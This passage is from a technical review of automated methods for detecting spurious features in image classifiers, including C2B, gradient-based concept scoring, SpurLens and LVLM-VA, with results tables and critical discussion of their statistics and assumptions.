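These results depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, but SAIA could run on a newer one. The most informative cases to repeat would be the "or" models and the reversed stereotypes, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning and expectations probably limited SAIA there. A better language model would not stop the image generator from drawing men.

### Starting from a description of the task

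SAIA can look at high-scoring photographs before it forms a hypothesis. *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents C2B, a method that instead starts from a text description of the classifier's task. C2B suits someone who has downloaded a classifier and has no labelled photographs.

A language model (Llama 3.1 8B) reads the description and lists attributes that might matter for each class, with their possible values. For "birdhouse", one attribute is shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. The language model writes a caption for each value, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse". C2B uses the caption to fetch 20 pictures, either through the search engine Bing or from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million images, and runs the classifier on them. The bias score of a value is

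(accuracy for this value) − (average accuracy for the attribute's other values)

If the classifier recognised 90% of rectangular, 80% of cylindrical and 40% of spherical birdhouses, the score for "spherical" would be 0.40 − 0.85 = −0.45.

Guimard and colleagues compared these scores with reference biases they calculated from two annotated datasets. CelebA labels 40 attributes per face, and ImageNet-X labels the ImageNet validation images for 16 factors, such as the object's orientation. They counted a reference bias as found if C2B named a similar attribute and both scores exceeded 0.05 in absolute value. The table also includes Bias-to-Text, an earlier method that needs labelled data and looks for common words in captions of misclassified images. The ImageNet-X figures are for a ResNet-50.

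| Dataset and method | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, C2B with Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| CelebA, C2B with CC12M | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| CelebA, Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-X, C2B with Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-X, C2B with CC12M | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet-X, Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |

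C2B finds more of the reference biases than Bias-to-Text does, without any labelled photographs. It still misses a high share of them, though some may count as missed only because C2B describes them in different words. Its errors about whether an attribute helps or hurts the classifier are more serious. On ImageNet-X, it gets this wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing. On CelebA with Bing, it gets this right in about 64% of the cases where it finds the attribute.

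Small samples probably explain much of this. With 20 pictures per value, a single extra mistake lowers the accuracy by 5 points, which is as large as the threshold for a bias. If the true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 9 points. Fetching several hundred pictures per caption would reduce this error with little extra effort. The reference is also noisy, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class and the calculation splits these by whether they contain the factor.

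Guimard and colleagues also used a question-answering model to label the images in both datasets for the attributes C2B had proposed. They recalculated the biases from these labels and scored the agreement from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). On CelebA, C2B scored 0.22 to 0.25 and Bias-to-Text scored 0.10. On ImageNet-X, C2B scored 0.20 to 0.32 and Bias-to-Text scored about 0.20.

A text description also limits which features C2B can propose. A language model can guess that the shape of a birdhouse matters, but nothing in the word "carton" suggests a watermark with Chinese characters. Singla and Feizi pointed out the same weakness in feature lists that people draw up from imagination. C2B is therefore better suited to features found in the real world, such as water around otters, than to features that come from how someone collected the pictures. It also compares different photographs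 instead of changing one, so its scores show where a classifier is less accurate but don't identify the cause.

### Starting from the network's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for spurious features inside the network. Their method needs photographs with ordinary class labels, but no labels for the spurious feature. They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures.

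1. For each class, collect the pictures that the network assigns to it, cut them into patches and record the activations of a late layer for each patch.
2. Find a small set of directions, here called concepts, that can reproduce these activations. The method uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of activations A as UWᵀ. The columns of W are the concepts and U holds the amount of each concept in each patch. No entry may be negative, so concepts can only add to one another.
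3. Take each picture that the network misclassifies. Calculate how its activations a should change to reduce the loss L, and move them that way: a′ = a − d∇L(a), where d is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Check which concepts the step switches on or off.
5. Give each concept the score

   S = ½(E_FN + E_FP)

E_FN is the share of missed pictures of the class in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which the step switches it off. E_FP is the share of pictures wrongly assigned to the class in which the step switches the concept off, minus the share in which the step switches it on.

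The network misses some waterbirds because they are on land. The bird is already visible in these images, so the concept for its features is usually on, and the step adds the missing water. In landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, the step removes the water. If the step switches water on in 14 of 20 missed waterbirds and off in 6 of 10 misclassified landbirds, with no changes the other way, the score is ½(0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as spurious if its score exceeds 0.55.

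The reasoning fails when a network misses a bird because it is blurred or very small. The concept for the bird itself may then be inactive, and the step would activate it and raise the score of a core feature. The threshold may also let through false alarms. On networks trained on coloured digits without bias, no concept scored above 0.7, but some may have scored between 0.55 and 0.7.

To test whether the network relied on the high-scoring concepts, Vitry and colleagues removed them from the activations and measured accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. For comparison, they removed the same number of random concepts. They also applied the method to a network that classifies hair as blond or not blond in CelebA, where gender is the known spurious feature.

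| Worst-group accuracy | Original network | High-scoring concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5% | 63.8 ± 4.0% | 43.7 ± 8.5% |
| CelebA | 43.4 ± 2.5% | 53.8 ± 4.1% | 45.4 ± 17.9% |

The 17.9-point improvement on Waterbirds is good evidence that the network relied on these concepts. The evidence from CelebA is weaker, because the worst group improved by 10.4 points over the original network but by only 8.4 over the random removal, whose results varied widely. If the ± values are standard errors, as the paper states, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 18 points.

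The method also describes the concepts automatically, using an image classifier that can assign any noun. On Waterbirds the labels were clear. They were mainly plants such as bamboo for landbirds, and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds. On CelebA they included "human hair" and "hair". For a network that recognises blond hair, those labels suggest a core feature, and a program that judged the concept by its labels alone would probably have classified it as one. Vitry and colleagues had to look at the patches to conclude that the concept responds to the shape and length of the hair, not its colour. Hair length is correlated with gender, which may be why removing the concept helped.

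The method needs enough errors from the network, and Vitry and colleagues suggest using deliberately difficult test pictures when a network makes few. It also needs access to the network's activations and gradients, whereas C2B needs only the classifier's answers and SAIA only its scores.

### Why the data cannot settle the judgement

Suppose two people have the same photographs, labels and trained network, which relies on jerseys to recognise "basketball". The jersey is spurious for the person who means the ball, but arguably core for the one who means the game. A program given only the photographs, labels and network gets the same input from both people, so it must give them the same answer, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

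More data from the same source would not help, because both people would label it the same way. They would disagree about pictures of a ball on a shelf, or of a game with the ball out of view. Adding such pictures to the training data would let the program learn what each person wants, but someone has to label them correctly.

For several findings in this section, it is hard to decide whether the feature is spurious. A classroom is not part of a teacher, but the surroundings are usually the only sign in a photograph that someone is a teacher. C2B showed that a face classifier detects high cheekbones better when people smile. Smiling is not part of having high cheekbones, but it lifts the cheeks and can make them more prominent. Li and colleagues leave such decisions to the people who will use the model, and state that SAIA's purpose is to reveal what a model depends on, not to assess whether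 that is harmful.

The argument shows that a program needs information about what the label should mean, but not that a person must examine every feature. For most words, ordinary usage may provide enough of this information. For example, a language model can answer that water is not part of an otter without anyone having to write this down.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, automate the judgement in this way. In their method, SpurLens, GPT-4 lists things that often appear in pictures of an object. For each suggestion it then answers four questions, shown here for a fire hydrant and a road:

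- Can a road exist without a fire hydrant? (It should answer yes.)
- Is a road part of a fire hydrant? (No.)
- Do all or almost all roads have a fire hydrant? (No.)
- Do all or almost all fire hydrants have a road? (No.)

SpurLens keeps only suggestions that receive the expected answer to all four questions. The questions work well for the hydrant, but their wording can accidentally decide an unclear case. The second question always has the form "part of a …", so for the jersey it becomes "Is a jersey part of a basketball?" The extra "a" makes "basketball" mean the ball instead of the game. The fourth question can discard important spurious features. Nearly every space bar has other keys beside it, so GPT-4 might reject "keys", although Singla and Feizi showed that a network relies on them heavily.

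### Does a written specification settle it?

If the data do not define a label, a person could write the definition once and have a program apply it to every picture. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this idea. Its method, LVLM-VA, uses a large vision-language model (LVLM), which answers questions about images, to reduce a network's reliance on spurious features in five steps.

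1. An expert writes a short description of each class. Knees with osteoarthritis, for example, have narrowed joint spaces and bone spurs.
2. The method selects the training pictures on which the network is most certain, because shortcuts are usually easier to learn than core features. In a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the selected pictures contained the spurious feature, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones.
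3. It calculates a heatmap for each picture and groups the pixels that raised the class logit into a few regions, seven for the medical images.
4. GPT-4o receives the picture, the regions and the class description, and states what each region covers and whether it is relevant. A second prompt turns the answer into yes or no.
5. Further training penalises the network for being sensitive to pixels in the rejected regions.

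The last step adds a penalty to the usual loss:

λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log ŷₖ)²

Here Aᵢ is 1 if pixel i lies in a rejected region and 0 otherwise, ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network's output less sensitive to pixels in the rejected regions.

Koebler and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays in which a letter marking the left or right leg appeared on 50% of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. They also used photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages were common with benign lesions and rare with malignant ones. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 3.0% to 19.1% for knees and from 23.0% to 44.6% for skin, while average accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point in both. The network still misclassified about four in five pictures in the worst knee group.

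The verdicts were better than these results suggest. Eighteen people with a data science background agreed with the choice of regions in 88% of cases. On the knee X-rays, the accuracy of the verdicts was 0.87 with GPT-4o, 1.00 with GPT-5 and 0.42 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a newer model can improve this step. But the paper defines accuracy by whether rejected regions really contain the spurious feature, while its supplement defines it as the share of regions with the spurious feature that the model rejects. Under the supplement's definition, a model that rejected every region would score 1.00.

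The larger problem is that a person had already judged which features were spurious. The prompts, printed in the supplement to *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2026), name those features. The prompt for skin lesions identifies bandages as spurious and describes what they look like. The prompt for knees does the same for the letters R and L, and the one for a third dataset, of handwritten digits, does it for grey squares in the corners. GPT-4o therefore only had to recognise a named feature in a picture. The verdicts do not show whether it could have worked out from the class descriptions alone that the letters are spurious. Repeating the experiment without the sentences about spurious features would test this directly.

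The skin lesion results offer some support for the written specification. The model also rejected regions with no bandage, because they lay outside the lesion. Koebler and colleagues note that this can remove features nobody had described, such as faint shadows and reflections. A rule that only the lesion matters covers all of these, because a lesion has a definite location. It would not help with blur across a whole picture, as in "Windsor tie", or with skin colour in "basketball".

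A specification can also contain a spurious feature. Benign lesions are described as having a small diameter, defined as covering only a small part of the image, and malignant lesions as typically covering a large area. The share of the image that a lesion fills also depends on how close the camera was. If doctors tended to photograph suspicious lesions from closer up, a network could learn the camera distance and still match this specification. An expert who wrote "diameter" and meant millimetres might not notice the problem until someone pointed it out.

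Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts may struggle to describe what they have learned by experience, and that core and spurious features are not always clearly distinct. A written specification is still useful because one description can replace thousands of separate judgements. Its gaps become visible only when a program finds a feature that its writer had not considered, and a person must then decide what the label should mean in that case.

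### Auditing models have spurious cues too

All of these methods use another model to generate, find, label or describe images, and that model may have learned shortcuts too. Hosseini and colleagues used SpurLens to measure such shortcuts in multimodal language models, which accept both images and text. For each suggested cue, such as a road for "fire hydrant", an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show the cue. SpurLens then prompts the language model with a question about whether the object is present, compares the answers for the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs, and keeps the cue with the largest difference. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, averaged over the objects.

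| Model | Object present: with cue, without cue | Object absent: with cue, without cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6%, 69.7% | 9.8%, 1.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 94.5%, 81.5% | 11.7%, 1.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 94.8%, 82.0% | 16.1%, 3.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.3%, 81.5% | 20.4%, 2.8% |

All four models miss more objects when the usual surroundings are absent, and report more objects that are not there when the surroundings are present. Choosing the cue with the largest difference exaggerates these effects, because some large differences arise by chance. Hosseini and colleagues therefore compared the differences SpurLens found with the largest difference from several random rankings, and those from SpurLens were consistently larger. They describe the method as needing no human supervision, but they inspected the ranked photographs for every cue and discarded those that the detector had ranked badly.

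Better instructions do not remove the problem. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe a picture before answering, its rate of false reports when a cue was present fell from 9.5% to 4%, but its recognition of objects without their cue also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%. Part of the problem comes from the image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Simple classifiers trained on the output of an image encoder showed a gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's. A language model that reasons better may therefore still receive misleading information about the picture.

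Random errors in an auditing model would mostly make its results less precise. Errors it shares with the audited classifier are worse, because they can hide a shortcut completely. For LLaVA and the object "bird", the strongest cue SpurLens found was a feeder. Suppose an auditor uses such a model to collect photographs of feeders without birds, to check whether a classifier labels them "hummingbird". If the model reports a bird at an empty feeder, the auditor will leave out that photograph, which may be one the classifier would have mislabeled.

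SpurLens avoids this error by using the dataset's human annotations to determine whether the object is present. Hosseini and colleagues use the detector only for the cues, because they expect detectors to have similar biases. Where no annotations exist, an auditor could run two models with different image encoders, and a person could check only the pictures on which their answers differ. For example, Qwen2-VL recognised snowmobiles almost equally well with and without their usual cue, while LLaVA did much worse without it. This method would not catch a cue that misleads both models.
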